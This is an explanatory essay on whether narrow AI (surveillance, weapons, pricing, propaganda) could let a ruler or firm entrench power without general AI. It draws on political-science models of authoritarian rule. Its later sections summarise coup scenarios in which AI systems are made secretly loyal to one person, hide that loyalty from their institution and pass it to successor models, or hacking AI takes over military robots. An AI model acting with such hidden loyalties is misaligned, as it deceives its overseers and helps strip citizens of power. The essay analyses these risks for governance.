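# Can narrow AI concentrate power without general AI? Surveillance, weapons, markets and propaganda

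## What counts as narrow AI, and what counts as concentrated power

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns how to do a task from data or experience instead of following instructions that somebody wrote out. Much of the AI that states and companies already run does a single job, such as comparing faces on camera with a list of wanted people, proposing targets to an officer, setting the price of petrol or picking the next video. Engineers call this narrow AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several large companies are trying to build, would do nearly all the mental work that people do.

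Suppose governments banned general AI and successfully enforced the ban. A president would still have cameras, phone records, drones and the algorithm that orders the state broadcaster's news feed. The owner of a payments company would still have the transaction data of millions of customers and the software that sets their fees. Whether either of them could use these to become irremovable depends partly on evidence and partly on how we define what the ban covers and how much power, held for how long, counts as irremovable.

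### Narrow in range, not in strength

A narrow AI system is built for one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that urges governments to stop AGI, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) explains how developers make one. They choose a numerical score for the task, which for image recognition might depend on the probability that the network gives to the correct label. They then adjust the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve the score, and repeat this a huge number of times. They have to train again for a different task, but because the method needs little more than a score, Aguirre thinks they could probably train a narrow system to outperform people at nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do.

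A face matcher turns a photograph into a string of numbers, compares it with the strings for the faces on file and returns the closest match. It can search a national register of passport photographs, which no border guard could memorise, but it cannot read the text on a passport.

Game engines are an extreme case of narrow AI. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts it as an early case of superhuman skill at a single task. Programs for Go and shogi followed, as did AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins more accurately than the most capable scientists. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) uses a scale on which a system is competent at a task if it outperforms more than 50% of people, expert above 90%, virtuoso above 99% and superhuman if it outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, Google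 DeepMind's Go program, is superhuman at Go but below competent at everything else.

Developers trained GPT-4, by contrast, to generate text, and it turned out to have many abilities that they had neither intended nor predicted. Aguirre considers such language models general because predicting text well takes so many different abilities, though some people call them narrow because their training consists of predicting words. Aguirre seems right, since the same model can draft a contract, fix a program and explain a rash. Yet he rates GPT-4 below human experts at its tasks. A general-purpose model, then, is one that users can apply to many unrelated tasks without rebuilding it, though it may be worse at each of them than a narrow system would be.

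Narrow and general AI also differ in how well a buyer can predict what they will do. A buyer can't predict a top chess program's next move, but knows it will be a chess move. A general-purpose model is unpredictable both in its answers and in the kinds of things it does. Narrow AI appeals to people who want power because it won't do anything outside its job, but someone must decide to get a new system for each new job.

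General AI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work and can act on its own. Published definitions differ in how much they require. What Aguirre calls full AGI performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts, which no single person does. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing a system on ten mental faculties and comparing its scores with those of a representative sample of adults. The faculties include perception, learning, memory, reasoning, social cognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-control. A system above the median on all ten would do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They argue that a serious weakness in even one faculty would probably leave a system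 unable to do some ordinary tasks.

The border between narrow and general AI is not sharp. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports their objection to an earlier DeepMind scheme that had only two settings. An image generator fails Aguirre's test for generality but can count as general-purpose under European Union law. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a model presumptively qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. A ban based on the European rule would therefore cover the large image and video generators that a propaganda ministry might want, while a ban based on Aguirre's test would not. Weather models have a defined task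 and probably fall outside the European category, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes.

### A strict ban and a limited ban

Aguirre distinguishes three properties of AI (autonomy, generality and intelligence) and considers systems that combine all three the most dangerous. He does not want to forbid all general AI.

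A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks or take complex actions in the real world without significant human oversight, or could easily be modified to do so. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots qualify. A system has strong generality if it has a wide scope, succeeds at tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence means matching human experts on the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

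His proposed rules get stricter with the number of properties in which a system is strong. A system strong in none faces no requirements. A system strong in one may need a safety review before deployment, depending on its use. With two, the developer must register the training with a national authority and later submit a safety case (a documented argument, open to audit, that the risk of major harm stays below a set level). With three, the authority must approve a safety plan before training starts, and the safety case must guarantee that the system is controllable and has a kill switch that nobody can remove. The formal tiers prohibit only models above a cap on computing power: 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use. Elsewhere in the essay, he says flatly that full AGI must not be built. These positions are consistent if he is right that no developer can currently give the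 guarantees required for systems strong in all three properties.

A ban based on this scheme could take two forms. A limited ban forbids only AI that is general, autonomous and superhuman at once, and leaves today's general-purpose models in use as tools. A strict ban forbids all general-purpose models and leaves only narrow systems. Aguirre argues for something close to the limited ban. The strict ban is mostly useful for analysis, because it isolates what narrow systems can do without a language model.

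| System | Strong in | Strict ban | Limited ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face matcher | Intelligence, for its one task | Legal | Legal |
| AlphaFold | Intelligence | Legal | Legal |
| Financial trading bot | Autonomy | Legal | Legal |
| Autonomous weapon | Autonomy, perhaps intelligence | Legal | Legal |
| GPT-4 | Generality | Forbidden | Legal |
| Full AGI | All three | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The rows for the face matcher and the autonomous weapon apply the essay's tests to systems the essay does not classify. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. It can be very good at this and still be narrow, so neither ban covers it. The same is true of a decision-support system, which is software that recommends targets or suspects to a person who formally decides.

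A cap on computing power would not catch such systems by accident either. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, by the estimate Aguirre uses, and AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of that. AlphaFold therefore used about one five-millionth of the computing power allowed under his training cap, and about 1/500 of the European threshold for general-purpose models.

Aguirre's scheme arguably assigns tiers by the wrong criteria. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes regulating by domain as well, and puts systems specialised for defence, financial markets or mass communication in a higher tier than general-purpose systems of equal capability. These are the domains where narrow AI could plausibly shift power. Aguirre concedes part of the point in a footnote, where he says that an expert system for virology should probably go in a higher tier even if it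 is narrow and takes no action by itself. He does not extend the exception to policing or weapons.

Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" for what would remain legal under the limited ban: AI that people control and use, as opposed to AI that rivals or replaces them. Control means that people stay closely involved and make the key decisions themselves, and that where a system does act alone, its makers can give a justified numerical estimate of the probability that it will overstep its limits. This protects people from the system but not from whoever operates it, since a face matcher that perfectly obeys the secret police is perfectly controlled. Aguirre treats concentration of power as a real concern that would remain under the ban.

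### Several narrow systems under one command

A police headquarters might own four narrow AI systems: one matches faces, one reads number plates, one maps who telephones whom, and one ranks residents by how likely they are to join a protest. An analyst feeds the output of one into the next, and an officer sends a patrol. Used together, the systems can take the police from a first suspicious call to an arrest, which none of them could do alone. Does the combination count as general AI, even though each part is narrow and legal?

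Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system as a whole, with its tools and modules, because testing the model alone reveals less and less about how the deployed product behaves. By that rule, evaluators should judge the police network as a single system. Aguirre likewise expects that a system made of limited parts could be highly general and highly capable while people keep control of it.

Still, the network fails most of his own test for generality. Its scope is wide, but it does only what its parts were trained for and can't learn new kinds of task. If the protesters stop telephoning and start passing notes in church, a person has to notice, work out what is happening and order a different tool. On the list of ten faculties, the machines supply a good deal of perception and memory, while the staff supply learning, planning and judgement about what the machines are missing. So a network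 of narrow systems counts as narrow as long as people, using ordinary software, connect the systems.

Under the limited ban, the police could give much of the joining to a language model, which could read the reports, query the databases, write the missing program and draft the order. The two bans differ most here, and the line between a tool and an autonomous system is moving. In March 2025 Aguirre could give GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy. A year later Burnell and colleagues described AI systems in general as having tools, acting on their environments and perhaps calling on other AI systems. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* has a five-step scale that can help draw the line. A system that carries out plans with human checkpoints is at level 2. One that operates for extended periods with delegated authority over outside actions is at level 3, where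 it begins to qualify for a stricter tier whatever its capability. By this measure, a language model that prepares arrests for an officer to approve is a tool, but one that runs the district for a month is hard to call a tool. Whether the second model breaks the limited ban would still depend on how skilled it is.

Narrow AI can fall short even on a single task. Driving looks like one task, and small AI systems do it fairly reliably, but Aguirre observes that driving reliably enough for road safety takes extensive knowledge of the world. Narrow systems may also have odd weaknesses that an opponent can exploit, and in police work and war, people look for such weaknesses.

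### What it means for power to be concentrated

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber, under which an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They define extreme concentration as a case where AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the actor or group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The wording does not require the AI to be general.

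The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours sets a still higher bar. Its profile *Extreme power concentration* describes an end state in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. A coup in one country, even a powerful one, would not meet that bar, since no single institution today makes all those decisions. 80,000 Hours points out that more than two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1% of world output.

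Power concentration here means that one person or a small group makes the decisions that matter and nobody else can check or remove them. It can exist within a country or across the world, and anyone making a claim about it should specify which. Counting only global power would exclude an irremovable dictator of a middling country and make narrow AI easy to dismiss, but the distinction is little comfort to the people who live there. Evidence that face recognition keeps one government in office would be serious evidence of concentrated power in that country but weak evidence of it worldwide.

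Seizing power and entrenching it are different problems, and a tool may help with one but be nearly useless for the other. Seizure means gaining power one did not hold, by a coup, by fraud or by dismantling legal checks. Entrenchment is a matter of degree and means making power already held much harder to take away. City-wide cameras, for example, help whoever already commands the police who watch them, but a colonel plotting against the government has no such access and may well be caught by them. Both seizure and entrenchment depend heavily on the coalition, the people whose active cooperation a ruler needs to stay in power, such as officers, police, officials and financiers.

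Power also takes several forms. Political power is control over offices and binding rules, coercive power is the ability to compel people by force or the threat of it, and economic power is control over goods, money or services that others cannot do without. Stead and Hobbs add a fourth kind, epistemic power, which is control over what people know and believe. Propaganda falls under epistemic power, but rulers usually value it as a means to the other three.

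States and firms hold different mixes of these powers. A state commands police and an army, while a firm normally commands neither and works under laws that others can change. A court can break the firm up, a regulator can fine it, and its board can dismiss the chief executive. A company that uses pricing software to squeeze every driver in a region has economic power and may do great damage with it. To become impossible to remove, it would also have to capture its government or make that government depend on it.

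### Three tests for the evidence

The first test is whether a mechanism works without general AI. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter on the website of his essay Keep The Future Human, Aguirre asks a similar question. For each risk on a long list that includes mass surveillance, he asks whether highly capable, autonomous and general AI would allow it in a way or at a scale not otherwise possible. He also says that existing systems are already bringing about many of these risks. His question is about what general AI adds, while the test here is about what remains possible without it. The answer may differ between the two bans, because some mechanisms that don't need AGI do need a language model.

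A mechanism can pass that test in theory without ever having worked in practice, so the second test is whether anyone has observed the software making a difference. A contract for cameras doesn't show that the cameras kept anyone in office, because a ruler who installs them and governs for another ten years might have done so anyway. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, according to 80,000 Hours, and autocrats entrenched themselves long before computers could match faces.

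The last test is whether the effect is large enough to give lasting control, and not only to cause harm. A wrong match can put an innocent man in prison, and a pricing algorithm can overcharge a whole city, but the government or company may be as easy to remove as before. To count as lasting control, an effect has to help a ruler or firm withstand the things that usually end their hold, such as a lost election, a mutiny, a general strike, a court order or a rival with a better product, and it has to keep working after opponents have had time to adapt.

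## What models of political rule say a ruler needs people for

Insiders have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted how authoritarian leaders lost office between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left by a constitutional route, such as an election, a vote of a ruling body or a hereditary succession. That left 316 leaders who had held office for at least a day, and he could establish clearly how 303 of them fell. Insiders, meaning people from the leader's inner circle, government or security forces, removed 205. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Svolik calls any removal by insiders a coup, even if no soldiers took part, so the 205 include Nikita Khrushchev,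 whom Leonid Brezhnev replaced in 1964.

Svolik concludes that an authoritarian ruler has two separate problems. The first is control, because a few people govern a great many who never agreed to it and might rise up. The second is power-sharing, because hardly any dictator has the resources to govern alone. He rules with generals, party officials and businessmen, any of whom might turn on him. No court can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, and either side can resort to violence.

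Repression links the two problems because soldiers who can put down a crowd can also overthrow the government. A ruler who depends on them therefore has to give them money, privileges and influence over policy. Tunisia's president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had come to power by removing his predecessor, kept his army small and badly equipped to reduce the risk of a coup. In Romania in December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse a crowd of about 100,000 that had turned against him in Bucharest. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force, and within three days he was under arrest. Svolik uses Ceaușescu's fall to illustrate the problem of control, but the protesters won only after the army stopped obeying him.

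The count covers only the threats that brought leaders down, and uprisings may be rare partly because police prevent them. Still, judging by the count, a system for watching generals' phones might protect a ruler better than one for watching city squares.

Svolik's account of how a dictator becomes irremovable supports the same conclusion. Most dictators start out as first among equals, and their allies can restrain them only by threatening to rebel. A dictator who takes a little more power than agreed often gets away with it, because the allies can't be sure that a rebellion would succeed. After several such steps, he may be too strong for them to stop, and Svolik then calls him an established autocrat. Svolik expects few dictators to reach this position, but it lasts once reached. A foreign army overthrew Saddam Hussein, an uprising overthrew Muammar Qaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of a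 stroke, so none of the three was removed by his own inner circle.

Anything that makes a plot less likely to succeed makes each of those steps safer for the dictator. Narrow AI could help a good deal with this, for example by flagging that two commanders who don't normally meet have spent an evening in the same building. But somebody has to run the program, usually a security chief, who is one of the dictator's allies.

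### Why members of a small coalition stay loyal

Selectorate theory offers an explanation of why many allies serve the same ruler for decades despite the danger they pose. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) defines the selectorate as the citizens who have a chance of joining the winning coalition, the group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In the Soviet Union it was nearly the whole adult population, since almost anyone had a tiny chance of rising to prominence. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, but the winning coalition consisted of the Republican Guard and his clan.

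*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives the formal version. W is the size of the winning coalition and S is the size of the selectorate. In each round the leader names her coalition and spends a budget on public goods, which benefit everybody, and on private rewards for coalition members. She keeps whatever is left. A challenger then makes a rival offer and the selectorate chooses between them. The leader loses office only if fewer than W members of her coalition choose her and at least W members of the challenger's coalition choose him.

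Suppose a leader has a budget of $1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would be worth $20 to each person. If the leader needs ten supporters, each can get $100 and will prefer the cash, but if the leader needs a hundred, each can get only $10 and would rather have the public good. The two options are equal at fifty supporters, so a leader who needs fewer than fifty does better to bribe them.

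Loyalty depends on the ratio of W to S. A challenger can reward defectors when he takes power, but he can't credibly promise to keep them on. Once in office he finds out who suits him best and rebuilds his coalition from the whole selectorate, so a defector's chance of a lasting place is W/S. With a coalition of ten, that chance is one in two if the selectorate is twenty and one in a thousand if it is 10,000. In the larger selectorate, the challenger would have to offer an officer an enormous sum up front to make him give up a secure income. The incumbent can therefore pay her supporters less and still keep them.

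Leaders therefore do best with a small coalition and a large selectorate, as in a country where everyone can vote but the government rigs the count. Coalition members want a coalition that is large relative to the selectorate, which they can get in a junta, where both groups are small, or in a democracy, where both are large.

Narrow AI could move the ratio either way. For example, a ruler might need 1,000 security officers and be able to recruit them from 100,000 suitable citizens, so that W/S is 1%. Software then lets 100 officers do the same work. If any of the 100,000 could still do the job, the ratio drops to 0.1%, and the remaining officers have more reason to be loyal because they are easier to replace. But if only specialists can use the software and the country has just 200 of them, the ratio rises to 50%, and they have less reason to be loyal because each can expect the next government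 to need him too. The officers who would lose their jobs also have a strong reason to oppose buying the software.

These are illustrations and shouldn't be used to calculate a real regime's ratio. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of selectorate theory, questions whether its two central concepts mean much in autocracies that have no formal rules for changing leaders or ignore the rules they have. It also questions how the theory's proponents measure the size of each group. The model also gives every coalition member equal weight, although a general with tanks near the palace counts for more than a provincial tax collector.

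### How one arrest can stop a protest

A few people can matter as much in a crowd of protesters as in a ruler's inner circle. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, explained this using each person's threshold, which is the number of other people who must already have joined a riot or protest before that person will join. The risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, so cautious people wait until more people have joined.

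He imagined 100 people in a square, one each with a threshold of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, and the two of them are enough for the person with threshold 2. The crowd grows one by one until the person with threshold 99 sees 99 others rioting and joins.

If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the riot ends with a single broken window. The first person still breaks it, but the next two people will join only if they see two rioters, and there is only one. The average threshold has gone from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost identical.

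If r(t) is the share of people protesting at time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. The protest stops growing when everyone willing to join a crowd of that size is already protesting.

An arrest can create the same kind of gap. If police remove the person with threshold 50 from the original crowd, the protest stops at 50 people. If they remove the person with threshold 1, it stops at one, and if they remove the person with threshold 0, it never starts. So police who can identify the boldest few in advance may need very little force on the day. A program that ranks residents by how likely they are to protest is an attempt to estimate thresholds. Face matching could also raise everyone's threshold, because a large crowd protects marchers less if police can identify them from video and visit them a week later.

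But the example depends on having exactly one person at each threshold. If there were two people at each threshold from 0 to 49, police could arrest both people with threshold 1 and everyone else would still join. They would do better to find the two people willing to go first.

Real people are also less consistent than the model assumes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran it with a little randomness, so that people joined too early or hung back about 3% of the time on average. They simulated groups of 100 whose thresholds clustered around 25. With fixed thresholds, only about a quarter of the protests reached nearly everyone, and the rest failed. With the randomness, participation climbed to 100% within about 25 rounds, or about ten in groups of 1,000, because someone always joined early by accident and filled the gap between thresholds. This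 makes it hard for police to stop a protest by arresting the first person beforehand, since that person may not yet know they will go first.

In groups of ten, however, the randomness helped much less and the outcome stayed hard to predict. A palace plot is closer in size to a group of ten than to a crowd of a thousand. In theory, then, identifying opponents early should work best against small conspiracies, which bring down most dictators, and less well against widespread anger.

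### Preventive repression as a game

Cheaper technology helps both governments and protesters, who have phones too. To find out who gains, Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, modelled an authoritarian government facing an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, which means monitoring, censoring and disrupting opponents before they can organise. More effort raises the probability, s, that the opposition never organises. The opposition chooses how much effort to put into mobilising, which raises the probability, g, that it brings down the government if it does organise. The government therefore falls with probability (1 − s) × g.

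Each side's payoff is 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, minus a penalty for its effort. Each chooses its effort without seeing the other's choice. Better technology lowers both sides' penalty for an extra unit of effort.

Dragu and Lupu prove that, in their model, the government always represses more as technology improves. Repression becomes easier, and the government expects a better organised opponent, which it wants to stop early. The opposition's effort may rise or fall, because organising becomes easier but the crackdown it expects is harsher.

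Invented numbers show why this does not guarantee that the ruler becomes safer. If s rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and g from 0.3 to 0.5, the probability of downfall drops from 12% to 10%. If g rises to 0.7 instead, it increases to 14%. Dragu and Lupu accept that the effect on a government's survival may change direction as technology advances.

The result is firmer for technology that only the government can use. Dragu and Lupu's example is automated facial recognition, which may be of little use to protesters. In this version of the model, repression rises, opposition effort falls, and the government is less likely to lose power. This is the clearest theoretical case that a narrow system can entrench a ruler. Technology that helps only the opposition also leads to more repression, but it leaves the government worse off, so a government that can ban it will. Dragu and Lupu expect rulers to be hardest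 to remove when they can choose which technologies to allow, for example by permitting cameras and blocking encrypted chat.

The model also predicts fewer massacres, because there are fewer protests at which police might shoot people. A country with little protest or violence may have contented citizens or heavy policing, so the effect of surveillance is hard to measure.

The model's main weakness for this question is that it treats the government as a single player, so no officer can refuse an order or change sides. Dragu and Lupu mention that leaders rely on agents, who want payment and may disobey, but they treat this as part of the cost of repression. The model therefore covers the problem of control but not the problem of power-sharing, which brought down most of the dictators Svolik studied.

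### What fear hides from a ruler

According to an older argument, repression makes rulers less safe. The economist Ronald Wintrobe (2001) starts his theory of autocracy from what he calls the dictator's dilemma, which is that a dictator can never be sure how much support he has. People who fear him hide their discontent, so he knows less about their views as he frightens them more. Wintrobe infers that repression alone won't keep a dictator in office. Timur Kuran, another economist, calls this concealment "preference falsification". As Macy and Evtushenko note, scholars have used it to explain why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union took almost everyone by surprise.

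*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) turns Wintrobe's idea into a formal model. When repression is heavy enough, neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how popular he is. He can then mobilise his security forces, which may prove unnecessary, or hold them back and risk leaving a challenge unopposed.

Surveillance software can record what people do without relying on them to report it. Phone locations, for example, may reveal a meeting that no informer reported. But a program that predicts disloyalty has to learn from examples, and a police state's examples are largely its own past arrests and informers' reports, which come from the same frightened population. People who know about the cameras also act loyal in front of them. Using face matching to confirm that a man attended a loyalty parade doesn't show whether he wanted to be there.

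So narrow AI probably eases the dictator's dilemma without solving it. It is better at finding organisation, which leaves traces in calls and movements, than at measuring opinion. That may be enough to keep a ruler in power for a long time, because his opponents don't know each other's opinions either. In Granovetter's example of a crowd in a square, people who would join a crowd of ten stay at home if they don't know that the other nine exist. A ruler can exploit this without knowing what any of them thinks, but he is in danger if a rally or a strike suddenly lets them discover each other. If both arguments are right, governments that use heavy surveillance should last longer and fall with less warning.

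### The balance between state and society

These models of repression assume that a dictator is already in place. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines how a free country might become a dictatorship, using an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In this view, liberty survives only in a narrow corridor where the state and society are about equally powerful. A country can leave the corridor if the state grows too strong for society to restrain, which produces a "despotic Leviathan", or too weak to govern, which produces an "absent Leviathan".

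Bullock and colleagues argue that AGI could upset the balance of power between the state and society in either direction. It could give the state unprecedented means of surveillance and control, or it could spread to private groups and leave the state unable to govern them. Their benchmark for AGI is a system that would rank in the top tenth of skilled adults on many kinds of mental work, though they also mention similarly powerful narrow AI.

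A ban on general AI seems to weaken the push towards despotism less than the push towards collapse. Narrow AI can watch people and predict who will organise, because these are well-defined tasks, and the state already has the police to act on the results. To cause collapse, private groups would need to rival the state in many fields at once, but a narrow system gives its owner an advantage in only one.

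Bullock and colleagues also worry about automating decisions that officials now make at their own discretion. An official who can refuse or delay is a small check on the government, and even narrow software can remove that check wherever a fixed rule can replace the official's judgment. But software has no effect if nobody acts on its output. Bullock and colleagues describe a fraud-detection model that flagged bogus companies for a tax department. Inspectors confirmed that the companies did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for handling the model's warnings.

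### Dividing up the work of ruling

The work of ruling can be split into six jobs to see which people a ruler could do without. Watching is finding out what people are doing. Judging is deciding who is a threat and what should happen to them. Arresting is using physical force against individuals, and fighting is using it against armed opponents. Administering is running the state's taxes, permits and payrolls. Producing is supplying the food, fuel and equipment that the other jobs depend on.

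| Job | What narrow systems could take over in principle | Whom the ruler still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Matching faces and number plates, mapping calls, flagging unusual meetings | Technicians, and someone to decide what to look for |
| Judging | Ranking suspects, applying a fixed rule to a standard case | People who set the rules and handle new situations |
| Arresting | Locating a suspect, locking a gate, blocking a bank card | Officers to make the arrest, and prison guards |
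| Fighting | Finding and attacking targets, steering drones | Commanders, crews who arm and repair the weapons, troops who hold ground |
| Administering | Assessing standard tax returns, checking claims, scheduling | Officials who handle exceptions and act on the results |
| Producing | Repetitive factory work, forecasting, running some machines | Most of the workforce |

Watching is the easiest task for a ruler to hand over to narrow AI. It used to take many informers and clerks, who spent most of their time recognising, sorting and cross-checking, work that narrow systems excel at. Only part of judging can be handed over. Software can rank a million residents overnight, but a person still has to decide what counts as suspicious.

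Arrests still require people willing to carry them out. A ruler can make fewer arrests by punishing people remotely, for instance by freezing an account or cancelling a travel permit. This works on people who have something to lose, but less well on the few with very low thresholds for acting against him, whom he most needs to stop.

The change in fighting could matter most for power-sharing. The Romanian protesters were saved because soldiers could refuse orders, which an autonomous weapon cannot do. If such weapons could do the work of an infantry battalion, the ruler would need the consent of a commander and a maintenance crew instead of several hundred soldiers. It is harder to say how few people would be enough for a coup, because plotters would first have to get control of the weapons.

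The choice of ban affects administering more than the other five jobs. Under the strict ban, narrow programs process the standard cases, while officials still read letters, draft orders and resolve confusion. Under the limited ban, general-purpose models could also do much of the officials' work, with far fewer officials checking them.

A ruler would still need producers under either ban. He needs farmers, electricians and dockers to work, but in ordinary times he doesn't need their support, so they aren't part of his coalition. They become a check on him when they strike, but a strike has to spread from person to person, as a protest does, so the same early arrests could stop it.

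A ruler who automated everything in the middle column of the table would depend on a smaller, more technical coalition. He would need far fewer informers, clerks and soldiers, but would still need commanders, arrest teams, senior officials, financiers and the engineers who keep the systems running. Narrow AI helps an incumbent entrench himself more than it helps a plotter seize power, because only the incumbent already employs such people.

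The engineers could become as dangerous to the ruler as soldiers were to earlier rulers, because a unit that can aim the drones or switch off the cameras can use that power to bargain with him. He can divide the passwords among rival units and have each watch the others, but every unit he adds makes the coalition he depends on larger again.

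## Scenario analyses of AI-enabled seizures of power, and which steps need general AI

Anyone planning a coup today has to find soldiers willing to join it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, describes how a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company might instead use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

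These scenarios assume much more capable AI than existed when they were written. It outperforms top human experts at weapons development, strategy, public administration, persuasion and hacking, and it controls robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. There would also be many copies of it. By 2030 the largest AI company might be able to perform about 10²³ operations per second, while estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies day and night.

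Both bans would forbid such AI. The scenarios are still useful because each is a sequence of steps, so a reader can remove general AI and see which steps fail. Scenarios can show that a route is coherent and what it depends on, but not how likely it is, since a story can be very unlikely as a whole even if every step is plausible.

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier. The first is singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one person or a small group. The second is secret loyalty, where they appear to serve an institution but work for someone else. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have far stronger AI than everybody else. Narrow systems can provide a crude version of singular loyalty, because a drone obeys whoever holds its controls, but secret loyalty is much harder for them to imitate. They can also give a few people an exclusive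 advantage, but only in one field.

### Weapons that obey one person

The simplest way to seize power uses the army's chain of command. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country close to war that buys AI-controlled robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief, and nobody wants to delay the purchase. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. He can then use some of them for a coup, even though his orders are illegal.

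This route needs general AI to replace the soldiers. Troops who take over a capital have to search buildings, guard prisoners, tell a clerk from a gunman and deal with a crowd that sits down in the road. It is hard to think of a single score that a machine could be trained to maximize and so learn to do all of this.

Obedience, however, takes no intelligence. Davidson and colleagues note that existing military AI just follows instructions and leaves its operators to make sure the orders are legal. They would like autonomous systems to refuse some orders, even when a commander insists the orders are lawful. A machine would need a broad understanding of law and politics to do that well. A strict ban on general AI would therefore rule out robot soldiers, including any that might refuse to join a coup.

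Narrow systems could still carry out part of a seizure of power. Armed drones could guard a palace, close the roads to it and threaten any unit that approached. Their owner would need a smaller coalition, but it would still have to include troops to hold the buildings.

In the August 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said a president could take this route without a brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy is obvious. He also thought US law might allow robots to follow only the president's orders, although this would go against the clear intention of the Constitution.

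### Hidden loyalties and hidden switches

The head of an AI company has no authority to command the army's robots, so he would have to make them loyal to him in secret. Davidson and colleagues suggest he could start with the AI that does his company's research, telling it to make the next generation of AI secretly loyal to him. Each generation would do the same to its successor, and eventually the army would buy weapons that one of these systems had designed.

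They distinguish this from a trojan, a hidden alteration that makes software misbehave on a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal system has to work out how to serve its master in situations nobody foresaw, and when to conceal what it is doing, which almost by definition requires general AI. The route also works best if AI has replaced the company's researchers, since human engineers might notice the plan and report it.

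A trojan in a weapon run by narrow AI could help a coup by disabling one type of drone at a critical moment, keeping units loyal to the government out of the fight. But it would do only what its makers had prepared, and the plotters would need accomplices at many suppliers. Davidson expects that even if general AI exists, hundreds of specialised systems will control hundreds of kinds of military equipment. He told AXRP that even a secretly loyal general model might find it very hard to put them all under its master's control, because military contractors might review the designs and notice flaws. This would probably be even harder for a few human conspirators.

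Narrow weapons do have one advantage for a plotter, who needn't worry that a drone with no goals of its own is hiding something. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that a company whose AI can hide its loyalties should worry that the AI is also hiding something from the company. Davidson doubted that this worry would stop a company that trusted its own tests.

### Hacking the army's machines

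Davidson and colleagues also imagine a president who shares the most advanced hacking AI with only a few senior officials. He breaks into the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. For this to work, the army must already depend on autonomous weapons, and the attacker must find flaws in many systems at about the same time. General AI could make the second condition easier to meet if one company's AI designed most of the weapons and reused faulty software across them.

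Finding software flaws is partly a narrow task. A program can test another program millions of times and record when it crashes, which gives developers a clear score to train on. Taking control of a working weapons network is much more varied work, including understanding an unfamiliar system and changing approach when something fails. Narrow tools could let a state's existing hackers attack more targets, but they would probably help more with disabling weapons than with commanding them.

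In April 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought AI was too limited to help significantly with a coup. In 2026 Anthropic built Claude Mythos, a general-purpose model that can find and exploit software flaws without human help, and judged it too dangerous for public release. It gave selected companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first. Davidson and colleagues had recommended roughly this order of release, but it let one private company decide who could use the model to defend themselves.

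A strict ban would forbid Mythos. Whether a limited ban did would depend on how the rule measured superhuman skill, since a model can be superhuman at hacking and ordinary at many other tasks. If Mythos were legal, it might let a smaller group disrupt communications or power supplies during a political crisis, but the group would still need people to obey it afterwards.

### Building an army in secret

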